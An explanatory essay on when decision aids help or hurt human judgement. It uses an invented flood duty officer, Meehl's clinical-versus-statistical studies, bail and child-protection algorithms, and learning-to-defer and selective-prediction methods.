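# When decision aids are most needed, and how they can show alternatives while people choose

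## What a decision aid does and what makes a situation unusual

A decision aid is a system that informs a decision a person still makes. Examples include flood forecasts and programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors or routes to drivers. Many current aids use a model, fitted to records of past cases, to estimate what will happen in a new case. This tends to work when the new case resembles past ones. But people most want help with cases that do not, and the records contain the least information about those. Engineers were writing about a version of this problem in the early 1980s, when the aids were control-room computers, and it has since occurred with decision aids in medicine, flood warning and war.

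### The duty officer

Suppose a duty officer is on call for a river valley in England. It is two in the morning, it has rained since the afternoon, and the officer must decide whether to issue a flood warning to several hundred homes near the river. If the officer issues a warning and the river stays within its banks, people lose a night's sleep and may take the next warning less seriously. If the officer issues no warning and the river floods, they wake to water in their homes. The officer has a forecast of the river level on a screen.

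The officer is invented, but the job is real. Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2020), in *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?*, interviewed six duty officers of the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England. The officers worked in pairs. One ran the forecasting model and judged its output, and the other decided whether to warn. The invented officer does both jobs. The real officers had two scenarios for the coming five days, a "best estimate" and a "reasonable worst case". They also knew a good deal that no model contained, such as a tree down across the channel, building work on the bank, and reports from volunteer flood wardens. One officer described rivers whose forecasts always had to be delayed by a day and given a slightly lower peak. Despite the uncertainty, the officers, whom one of them called "the last ones on the line", had to decide whether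 or not to warn.

An aid can help the officer at different points in this decision. An aid that predicts might forecast that the river will peak at 4.1 metres at five o'clock. An aid that recommends presents a single answer or action as best, such as issuing the warning now. An override is the officer's decision to depart from that recommendation. An aid that lays out options shows several actions, such as warning everyone now, warning only the lowest streets, or waiting an hour for the next gauge reading, along with the evidence relevant to each.

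All three can use the same forecasting model, but they differ in how much of the decision they leave to the officer. Before a forecast of "4.1 metres" can lead to a warning, someone has to decide how high a river must be for a warning to be worth the risk of a false alarm. An officer given only a prediction must choose that threshold on the night, whereas a recommendation uses one its designer chose months earlier. In practice, a prediction can also work as a recommendation, for example if the agency's rules require a warning whenever the forecast passes 4 metres. The real officers had similar guidance, which tied warnings to the best estimate, but they sometimes departed from it. For thunderstorms, where they knew the models were weak, they might warn based on the worst case instead, although one officer called this "technically against procedure".

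Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of medical software. Some tools augment a person's abilities, as a microscope does for the eye. Others take over part of the work and leave the clinician to monitor and evaluate the output. A plot of the river level over the past six hours is the first kind of tool. A recommendation to issue a warning is the second kind, and an officer who relies on it gets less practice at the work it takes over.

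### Three kinds of unusual night

A situation can be unusual because it is rare in the past data, because it falls outside the range of that data, or because conditions have changed since the data was collected. Each can cause a model trained on that data to fail, but in a different way.

Rare events have little influence on how a model is fitted. If the valley has flooded badly on three nights in forty years, the record contains three such days among 14,610. A developer fits a model by making its errors small over the whole record, so those three days barely affect the total error. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for whether river models obey the laws of physics, lists the small weight of the largest events in the usual scores as one reason why a good fit to past river flow can mislead. Severe nights are rare even across a whole country. The Flood Forecasting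 Centre's *annual review 2024 to 2025* (2026) grades each day's highest forecast risk anywhere in England and Wales as green, yellow, amber or red. In a year with fifteen named storms, there were 18 amber days and no red ones, and a single valley would have had fewer amber days.

Suppose more rain falls tonight than on any night in the record. The model has no comparable case to draw on, so its forecast depends on how the fitted curve continues past the last data point. The curve may flatten, and doubling the rain would then hardly raise the river forecast. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained a type of neural network common in flood forecasting on 196 Swiss river catchments. They found a ceiling on the flows it could predict, well below the extremes in its own training data. Such a model can therefore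 fail to forecast a flood even when the record includes larger ones.

A night can fall outside past data even if no single measurement breaks a record. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. If each day is described by six quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and the water already in the soil, and each quantity is sorted into ten bands, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible combinations. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 days, which can cover at most 1.5% of them. This figure overstates the danger, since many of the missing combinations could never occur in nature. But moderate rain on deep snow during a sudden thaw may be new to the model even though each of these conditions has occurred in the valley many times.

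Changed conditions are a different matter, because the past data may be plentiful and simply out of date. Machine-learning researchers write X for the inputs to a model and Y for the outcome, and they separate two changes:

- In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes: some inputs become more or less common, while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
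- In a *concept shift*, P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes, so that the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) the example is a hospital's revised treatment protocol: the patients arrive with the same features as before, but those features no longer predict the same results.

The officer could face either kind of shift. A wetter climate brings more nights of heavy rain, which is a covariate shift, and moves rainfall towards levels that the record covers barely or not at all. If builders have paved the fields upstream, the same rain now reaches the river faster, which is a concept shift. Both shifts can also happen at once, and according to the healthcare paper, a remedy designed for only one will then not be enough.

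The paved fields are probably the worse problem for the officer, because nothing on the screen looks unusual. A program can compare tonight's rainfall with the record and flag an unprecedented total. But it has no basis for flagging an ordinary total that now affects the river differently, unless someone has been checking its recent forecasts against actual river levels.

None of this shows that a person would do better. The officer may have worked ten winters and seen one serious flood, which is less experience than the model's record contains. But the officer may have a reason to expect something different tonight, such as knowing that water runs off tarmac or having just had a call from a warden about the tree. How far such reasons make up for limited experience would have to be measured.

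### What the errors cost

This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 ordinary nights and 10 unusual ones. The aid errs on 5% of the ordinary nights and 60% of the unusual ones. The officer, working alone, errs on 15% and 40%. An error does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary night and 100 on an unusual night. The last row of the table is for a perfect switch, which uses the aid's answer on every ordinary night and the officer's on every unusual night.

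| Who decides | Errors on 1,000 ordinary nights | Errors on 10 unusual nights | Share of nights right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 50 | 6 | 94.5% | 650 |
| Officer alone | 150 | 4 | 84.8% | 550 |
| Perfect switch | 50 | 4 | 94.7% | 450 |

The aid easily beats the officer on the usual measure, the share of nights right, but it does worse on cost because six errors account for 600 of its 650 units. An aid that was right on every ordinary night and wrong on every unusual one would score 99% and cost 1,000 units. Nystrom similarly complains that manufacturers often test medical tools on simulated cases in which the tools will look effective, the "so-called ordinary occurrences", when they should use simulations to find where the tools fail.

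The table also shows what "most needed" means. Ten nights account for 400 of the officer's 550 units, so help on one of those nights is worth far more than help on an ordinary night. But on those nights, the aid makes matters worse if the officer simply follows it.

The result depends on the factor of 100. If an unusual error counts *c* times as much as an ordinary one, the aid's total is 50 + 6*c* and the officer's is 150 + 4*c*. The two are equal at *c* = 50. Below that, the aid alone is the better choice, even though it makes more errors on unusual nights. The totals also treat a false alarm and a missed flood as equally serious, which no real agency would do, and the perfect switch assumes that somebody knows in advance which nights are unusual.

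### What automation leaves to the person

So far, either the officer or the aid has decided alone, but a real officer sees the aid's answer while deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that this can happen even when other information contradicts the answer. An officer with this bias can still override the aid but seldom does, and so may err on unusual nights at a rate closer to the aid's 60% than to the officer's own 40%.

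The worry about that 40% is an old one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator keeps the hardest cases, and losing the easy ones makes the hard ones harder. Physical and mental skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again in an emergency. Operators also need time to build a sense of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to do this, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't. Nor can people keep up an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Finally, if a firm installed the computer because it decides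 better than the operator, Bainbridge considered it an "impossible task" for the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable.

Her argument applies to the perfect switch, which leaves the officer only 10 nights in 1,010. If the loss of practice raised the officer's error rate on those nights from 40% to 50%, the switch would cost 550, no better than an officer who had never had an aid. At 60% it would cost 650, the same as the aid alone. To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

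Flood officers' work differs from plant operators', and the officers Arnal and colleagues interviewed still interpreted and corrected forecasts themselves. But they did this on a rota, a week at a time, on top of another job, so they had little practice to lose.

The aid works best on nights when a mistake would do little harm and worst on nights when the officer most needs help. People who accept this draw four different conclusions from it. Some would still follow the prediction and keep overrides rare, because an officer who overrides it in the mistaken belief that tonight is special raises the chance of error from 5% to 15%. Others would build something close to the switch, an aid that advises only where it helps and otherwise leaves the case to the officer without advice. This is known as deferral.

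A third group would change what the officer sees. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed aids that give evidence for and against each option but make no recommendation. He called this approach evaluative AI, and allowed that recommendations may still be the best way to make decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that takes up his approach, acknowledges that it demands more mental effort, which is a real drawback for an officer making decisions at two in the morning.

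The remaining doubt applies to all of these arrangements. Whatever the screen shows, the officer may have too little time, information and practice to control the outcome, but will still have to explain the decision to an inquiry afterwards. The people running it will know how the night ended and may think the flood was more foreseeable than it was.

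## The case for following the prediction and limiting overrides

People who want to keep overrides rare rely on a long series of studies comparing experts with formulas. The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early ones in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence and makes a forecast, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table of past results, turns the evidence into a forecast. Meehl was asking only about how the evidence is combined, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression as one of its inputs.

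*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from Meehl's book, describes a comparison of two ways to predict first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers along with further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, and the counsellors' at 0.35 and 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

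Another study is closer to the flood officer's position. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviewing them. Eleven were less accurate than an equation, and the other three beat it by margins that could easily have been luck. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction first still tended to be less accurate than the equation, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

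Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he decided which to include. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. He restated the case with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in 1989, when there were many more studies.

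Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined the studies in a meta-analysis and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), had already counted the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Of these, 64 clearly favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 clearly favoured the experts. "Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, although Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do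 better.

None of this evidence comes from studies of rivers, but it suggests that the officer may not be able to improve on the forecast, even with information the model doesn't use.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognized that some predictions should be overridden. Suppose an equation gives a professor a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night, and a researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The researcher should discard the 0.84, because the cast will keep the professor at home and the equation leaves out broken legs, which are too rare to be worth including.

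Grove and Meehl accept the example. They also grant that many kinds of exceptional fact, each rare, may together affect a good share of cases. But they doubt that most exceptions people see closely resemble the cast. Anyone can check a cast by looking, and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans for the evening. A parole board that thinks a prisoner's new job will keep him out of trouble is less sure of the fact and much less sure of its effect. The officer's fallen tree is somewhere in between. A warden can confirm that it is there, but how far it will raise the water depends on where it has lodged and how much debris it catches.

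Grove and Meehl support this with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases and agree in 80. They have the same score on those 80, so any difference comes from the other 20. If the expert was right in 12 of those and the formula in 8, the expert would finish four cases ahead. Since the studies find that experts do no better than formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that experts who depart from a formula because they see a broken leg tend to be wrong.

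That conclusion is a little too strong. In the 64 studies where the two were equally accurate, the experts must have been right in about half of the disagreements. Many disagreements also involve no special facts, and the expert may have weighed the ordinary ones badly, or differently from the week before. Grove and Meehl point out that such lapses could hide a smaller number of good overrides, in which case discouraging all overrides would make predictions worse. They knew of no study that had tested this. They advised overriding only for a clear broken leg and setting a high threshold for what counts as one.

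A feeling that tonight is unlike any other night would not meet that threshold. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once, using a revolver with either one bullet or five. The prisoner should choose the one with one bullet, even though a single round gives the averages no chance to even out. This comparison assumes that the odds are right, however, and on a night of record rain the officer has reason to doubt the forecast's odds. Grove and Meehl answer a similar worry about using a formula in a new clinic. They say the formula will probably lose some accuracy but keep part of its lead, unless there is a positive reason to think the patients there are very different. Newly paved fields upstream would give the officer that kind of reason to doubt the forecast.

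### An officer who sees too many exceptions

An officer who is good at spotting unusual nights can still make more errors by overriding the aid. In the duty officer's example, the aid errs on 5% of ordinary nights and 60% of unusual ones, while the officer errs on 15% and 40%. Suppose the officer follows the aid except on nights that look unusual, and marks 9 of the 10 unusual nights and only 100 of the 1,000 ordinary ones. Of the 109 marked nights, 100 are ordinary, and on those the aid would have done better.

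The expected errors are:

- ordinary nights: 900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.15 = 60
- unusual nights: 1 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.40 = 4.2

An officer who always followed the aid would make 50 errors on ordinary nights and 6 on unusual ones. Overriding therefore adds 10 errors on ordinary nights and prevents 1.8 on unusual ones. It reduces total harm only if an error on an unusual night is more than about 5.6 times (10 ÷ 1.8) as harmful as one on an ordinary night.

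With the factor of 100 used earlier, this officer should override, because the total loss is 480 units, compared with 650 for the aid alone. The same habit of overriding would do harm at a college choosing students, where one mistake is about as bad as another. Most of the studies behind Meehl's case only counted correct predictions, so they apply more directly to the college's decisions than to the river officer's.

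The break-even point rises in proportion to the number of false exceptions. If the officer marks *F* ordinary nights and *H* unusual ones, overriding adds 0.10*F* errors and prevents 0.20*H*, so the break-even factor is *F* ÷ 2*H*. An officer who marked 500 ordinary nights and 5 unusual ones would do no better than picking nights at random, and overriding would be worthwhile only above a factor of 50.

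This assumes that the officer and the aid are each as accurate on marked nights as on unmarked nights of the same kind. That is unlikely to be quite true, since something made the officer mark those nights. The table changes one error rate at a time. In the third row, the aid still makes 50 ordinary errors in total, but more of them fall on marked nights.

| Accuracy on marked nights | Ordinary errors added by overriding | Unusual errors prevented | Overriding pays if an unusual error costs |
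|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on unmarked nights | 10 | 1.8 | more than 5.6 times an ordinary one |
| Officer errs on 30% of marked ordinary nights | 25 | 1.8 | more than 13.9 times an ordinary one |
| Aid errs on 15% of marked ordinary nights | 0 | 1.8 | anything at all |
| Officer errs on 60% of marked unusual nights | 10 | 0 | never pays |

The second row describes an officer who marks confusing nights and is also confused by them. In the third, the officer has noticed something that makes the aid less accurate. In the fourth, the officer recognises an unusual night but can't predict the river any better than the aid can. So the case for limiting overrides depends heavily on what professionals are responding to when they override.

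### How an aid can make a person worse

The officer in that calculation either follows the aid or ignores it. In practice, a person often forms a view and then tries to reconcile it with the aid's prediction. The resulting decisions can be worse than those the person would make alone, even if the aid is much more accurate than the person.

If the choice on the same 1,000 ordinary nights is simply whether to warn, and the officer's errors are independent of the aid's, the two will disagree on 185 nights. The aid is right on 142.5 of these, or 77%, so the officer must pick the right side in more than 77% of disagreements to improve on it. An officer who picked sides at random would make 100 errors, fewer than the 150 made working alone but twice the aid's 50.

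In experiments, people who see an algorithm's recommendations often predict better than people who do not, but worse than the algorithm itself. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that Green and Chen found this pattern in 2019, and that the shortfall against the algorithm was significant. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues which suggests that this happens because people tend to blend their own judgement with the algorithm's. As a result, they rely on it too much when they know something valuable and too little when they do not.

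An officer who splits disagreements with the aid evenly has an error rate halfway between their own and the aid's 5%. The officer could do worse than before the aid arrived only if something else went wrong, such as the aid making them less careful. If the officer's own error rate rose from 15% to more than 25%, the halfway point would exceed 15%, and the officer would have done better without the aid.

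On unusual nights this can happen even if the officer is just as careful. Halfway between 40% and 60% is 50%, which is worse than the officer does alone. To gain anything from looking at the screen on those nights, the officer would have to choose correctly in more than 69% of disagreements.

Consulting an aid makes sense only if the person can often tell whether they or the aid is wrong this time. If they know only which is more accurate on average, they should side with that one every time. The person needs facts that the aid lacks, or some way to check its answer after seeing it. A driver can see that a suggested road is closed, but an officer who is told at two o'clock that a river will peak at five has much less to check. The officer and the forecast also need to be wrong on different nights, since the officer cannot correct an error that both have made.

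### What professionals respond to when they override

In bail decisions, a judge chooses whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The accuracy of judges' overrides is hard to measure because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to estimate it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

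A small group of judges beat the algorithm, and *Man and machine* reports how they differ from the rest. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating conditions or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble before trial. An out-of-state address seems to be the kind of false broken leg that worried Meehl, because it is easy to see and makes it plausible that the defendant will leave town.

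Other studies also support limiting overrides. In *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, McCafferty used records of young offenders in Ohio and found that their original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the levels staff had adjusted. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. At a flood agency, an officer who intervened this way would do worse than one who picked nights to intervene at random.

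The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home is high enough, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. During the tool's first months, the fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

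De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and around 30% of the others. The outcomes of these investigations support the workers' choices, because social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers showed much less sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

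So these workers did not follow the screen blindly, but the tool was of some use to them. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But a "wrong" score in this study means one that differed from the recalculated score. The workers moved towards the answer the formula would have given with the right inputs. That does not show they could beat the formula when it was working properly, so Grove and Meehl could accept all of these numbers.

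The workers also had advantages that a flood officer may lack. They could look up the correct records behind a faulty score. An officer could make a similar check if a river gauge stuck while a camera showed the water rising. But in record rain, the gauge may be working perfectly and the model may still be wrong, and then there is no correct record to look up. The workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Their study is retrospective, so it cannot separate the effects of these advantages.

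A more recent trial suggests that what workers know about an aid also matters. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which hundreds of child-protection professionals effectively combined an algorithm's predictions with their own judgement. In this setting, the workers had a built-in advantage over the algorithm and a clear idea of what went into it. Knowing what goes into the model would also help an officer decide when to depart from its forecast. The model already includes the rain, so raising the forecast because it is raining hard counts the rain twice. The warden's phone call is a much better reason to depart from the forecast, because the model does not include it.

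An agency could build this into its rules by asking officers to name a fact the model lacks before they override it. It could also tally how often overrides turn out right or wrong, as Grove and Meehl suggest a clinic do for a formula it doubts. They expect a few hundred cases to be enough. That would work for overrides on ordinary nights, but in a valley with three bad floods in forty years, it would take centuries to collect even a few dozen of the nights when an override matters most.

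## The case for aids that advise only where they help

Rules that limit overrides still leave the officer to work out which forecasts to reject, and most judges in the bail study did this badly. Software could instead show the officer a forecast only when it is likely to improve the decision. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, argue for this using data from an earlier experiment. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, then saw an algorithm's prediction and could change their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final prediction less accurate.

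### Two reasons to withhold advice

An aid can withhold its answer because the answer is likely to be wrong, or because the person is likely to be right without it. These reasons are easy to confuse because the person sees no advice in either case, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose a flood forecast has a 90% chance of being right, and an officer who knows the river well has a 95% chance. A rule based only on the aid's accuracy would show the forecast, although the officer is better off without it. If the forecast instead has a 60% chance and the officer 50%, a rule that withholds every forecast below 70% would withhold this one, although it is slightly more likely to be right than the officer.

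Selective prediction considers only the aid's performance. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines it as a model that makes predictions and a second function that determines whether to release each one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers, and risk is its average loss on those cases. Withholding more answers lowers coverage and should lower risk. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result in which an image classifier answered 60% of the time, and the right label was missing from its top five guesses for only 2% of the images it answered.

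The standard way to set the threshold is Chow's rule, from 1970. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and *c* to a withheld answer. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty for showing it is 1 − *p*, so the aid should show it when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the aid shows an answer only when that answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

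But the penalty for withholding a forecast depends on what the officer does next. If *c* becomes the officer's own chance of being wrong tonight, the rule becomes the one behind learning to defer, which is to show the forecast only when the aid is more likely than the officer to be right.

### How a model learns to defer

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the method. The training data hold three things for each past case: the inputs *x*, the true outcome *y*, and the decision *m* that a human expert made. Training fits two components together. A classifier *h* produces an answer, and a rejector *r* takes the value 0 to use that answer or 1 to hand the case to the expert. The loss is

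L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y]]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A case therefore costs 1 if whoever decided it was wrong. The loss is lowest when the rejector hands over every case in which the expert's chance of being right, P(m = y | x), is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer.

The number of errors changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so developers train on a smoother substitute that Mozannar and Sontag derived in 2020. The model scores each possible answer and the option to "defer", then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each training case raises the share of the true answer. It raises the share of "defer" too, but only if the expert got that case right, so training takes the expert's errors into account.

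Suppose that on nights like tonight the river floods 60% of the time and the officer has been right 70% of the time. Training moves the shares for "flood", "no flood" and "defer" towards 35%, 24% and 41%, which are in proportion to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. "Defer" has the largest share, so the aid leaves the decision to the officer.

With enough data, this method would find the perfect switch from the duty officer's example. The factor of 100 would not change this, because on any one night it multiplies the aid's errors and the officer's equally. But the rejector has to estimate how often the officer is right on unusual nights, and the valley has had only a few such nights, probably with different officers on duty.

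A person's accuracy also varies over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether an expert was right on the recent cases it passed to them, and passes on fewer cases if the expert is getting worse. It beat ordinary learning-to-defer methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts were simulated. A flood officer would rarely handle enough deferred cases for the system to detect a decline.

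Other deferral studies deal with several experts at once. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), an algorithm learned to send images to the most suitable of three groups of human labellers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts who are overloaded, which is closer to a flood agency's situation in a storm.

### An experiment on when to advise

In the scheme above, the machine decides every case it does not hand over to a person. Noti and Chen instead leave every decision to the person, and their software controls only whether the person sees the algorithm's prediction.

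Their participants acted as a judge's adviser. Each read a description of a defendant and estimated the chance, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, that the defendant would break the terms of release. An existing algorithm, which Green and Chen had trained on 47,141 real cases, produced its own estimate. An advising policy then used the description and both estimates to determine whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate. Participants who saw it could revise their answer.

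To build the policy, Noti and Chen used 6,250 predictions that 250 people made in an earlier study. They labelled each prediction "advise" if the algorithm had been closer than the person to the true outcome and "do not advise" otherwise, then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the label. In the main experiment, 1,096 participants from the online platform Mechanical Turk each judged 50 defendants. Noti and Chen randomly assigned the participants to five groups, which differed in when people saw the algorithm's estimate.

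| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Right choice to show or withhold | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always, after their own first estimate | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |
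| *Algorithm alone, no person* | | 0.801 | 0.603 |

The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. People scored higher on both with the learned policy than with constant advice, even though they saw the algorithm's estimate only 37% of the time. But they did only about as well as the algorithm alone, ahead on one score and behind on the other, so someone who favours simply following the prediction could fairly ask what the person added. The best evidence that people can add something is in the fifth row, where they easily beat the algorithm, but the policy in that group used the true outcomes, which no real aid has.

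Selective advice also changed how people behaved. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, people adopted it exactly in 74% of the cases where the learned policy showed it, compared with 31% under constant advice. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates started to imitate them. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and these participants almost stopped predicting it too, even though people were more accurate than usual when they did. People advised by the learned policy continued to make these accurate predictions.

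If a risk above 30% counts as high, people using the learned policy wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, down from 38% with constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, up from 42%. The same pattern in flood warnings would mean fewer false alarms but more unwarned homes, which should worry a flood agency. The policy's training labels recorded only which estimate was closer to the outcome, so an agency would have to give missed floods extra weight.

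### Choosing how much help to give

An aid can also offer something between a full answer and no help. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained software to choose among four kinds of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, and a button that reveals both. They used reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards to learn which action works best in each state. Each of the 64 states combined the topic of the question, the person's earlier results, how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and whether the AI's answer was right.

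The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. The researchers first gave 142 people varied kinds of help, largely at random, and recorded the results. The software kept a table with a value for each kind of help in each state, and adjusted the values using

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the kind of help, *r* the reward, *s′* the next state, and α the size of each adjustment. γ sets how much later rewards count. To optimize for correct answers to the current question, the researchers set γ to zero, so each value came to reflect how often people in that state had answered correctly with that help. Another version, meant to teach people, rewarded correct answers on later questions that they answered without help.

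In experiments with 316 and 964 participants, people using the accuracy version did better than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, participants who liked effortful thinking got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. The learning version taught more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only to people who disliked effortful thinking.

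These results depend on the software being given the answer key, which showed whether the AI was right. For people who liked effortful thinking, the software mostly learned to give no help when the AI was wrong. In its 2026 account of the research, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes this input as the AI model's confidence. In the 2024 paper, the input was whether the AI was actually right, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues call unrealistic. The experiments show how valuable it would be to know when an aid is wrong, but they do not show that an aid can detect its own errors.

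### What people do when the advice is missing

Learning to defer assumes that a person who gets no advice will decide as if the aid did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who read real cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. An AI model gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For one group, the model withheld all its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

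On the conditions where the prediction was wrong or withheld, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, and 55% when the model withheld them. Withholding removed the increase in unnecessary treatment that wrong predictions had caused. But with predictions withheld, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this.

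A flood officer could make the same mistake and take a blank forecast to mean nothing to report. Training might help. Among clinicians who had used decision aids before, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 for the others. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the difference may have other causes.

### Recognising an unusual case

A real aid does not have the correct answers to check its forecasts against. It has to estimate from past data whether tonight's forecast is reliable, but on an unusual night those same data make the forecast unreliable.

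A low confidence score often means that a case is a close call rather than an unfamiliar one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) separates ambiguity rejection, which withholds answers on close calls, from novelty rejection, which withholds answers on cases unlike the training data. If warnings start at 4 metres, a forecast of 3.98 metres is a close call even when the night's conditions are familiar. Record rain unlike anything in the training data may produce a confident but unreliable forecast of 3 metres.

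Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs work in one of two ways. Some compare a new case's features, the numbers the network computes just before it gives an answer, with those of the training cases, and flag the case if they are far apart. Others flag a case if the network gives a low probability to its best answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures whether a case is unfamiliar. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates the two.

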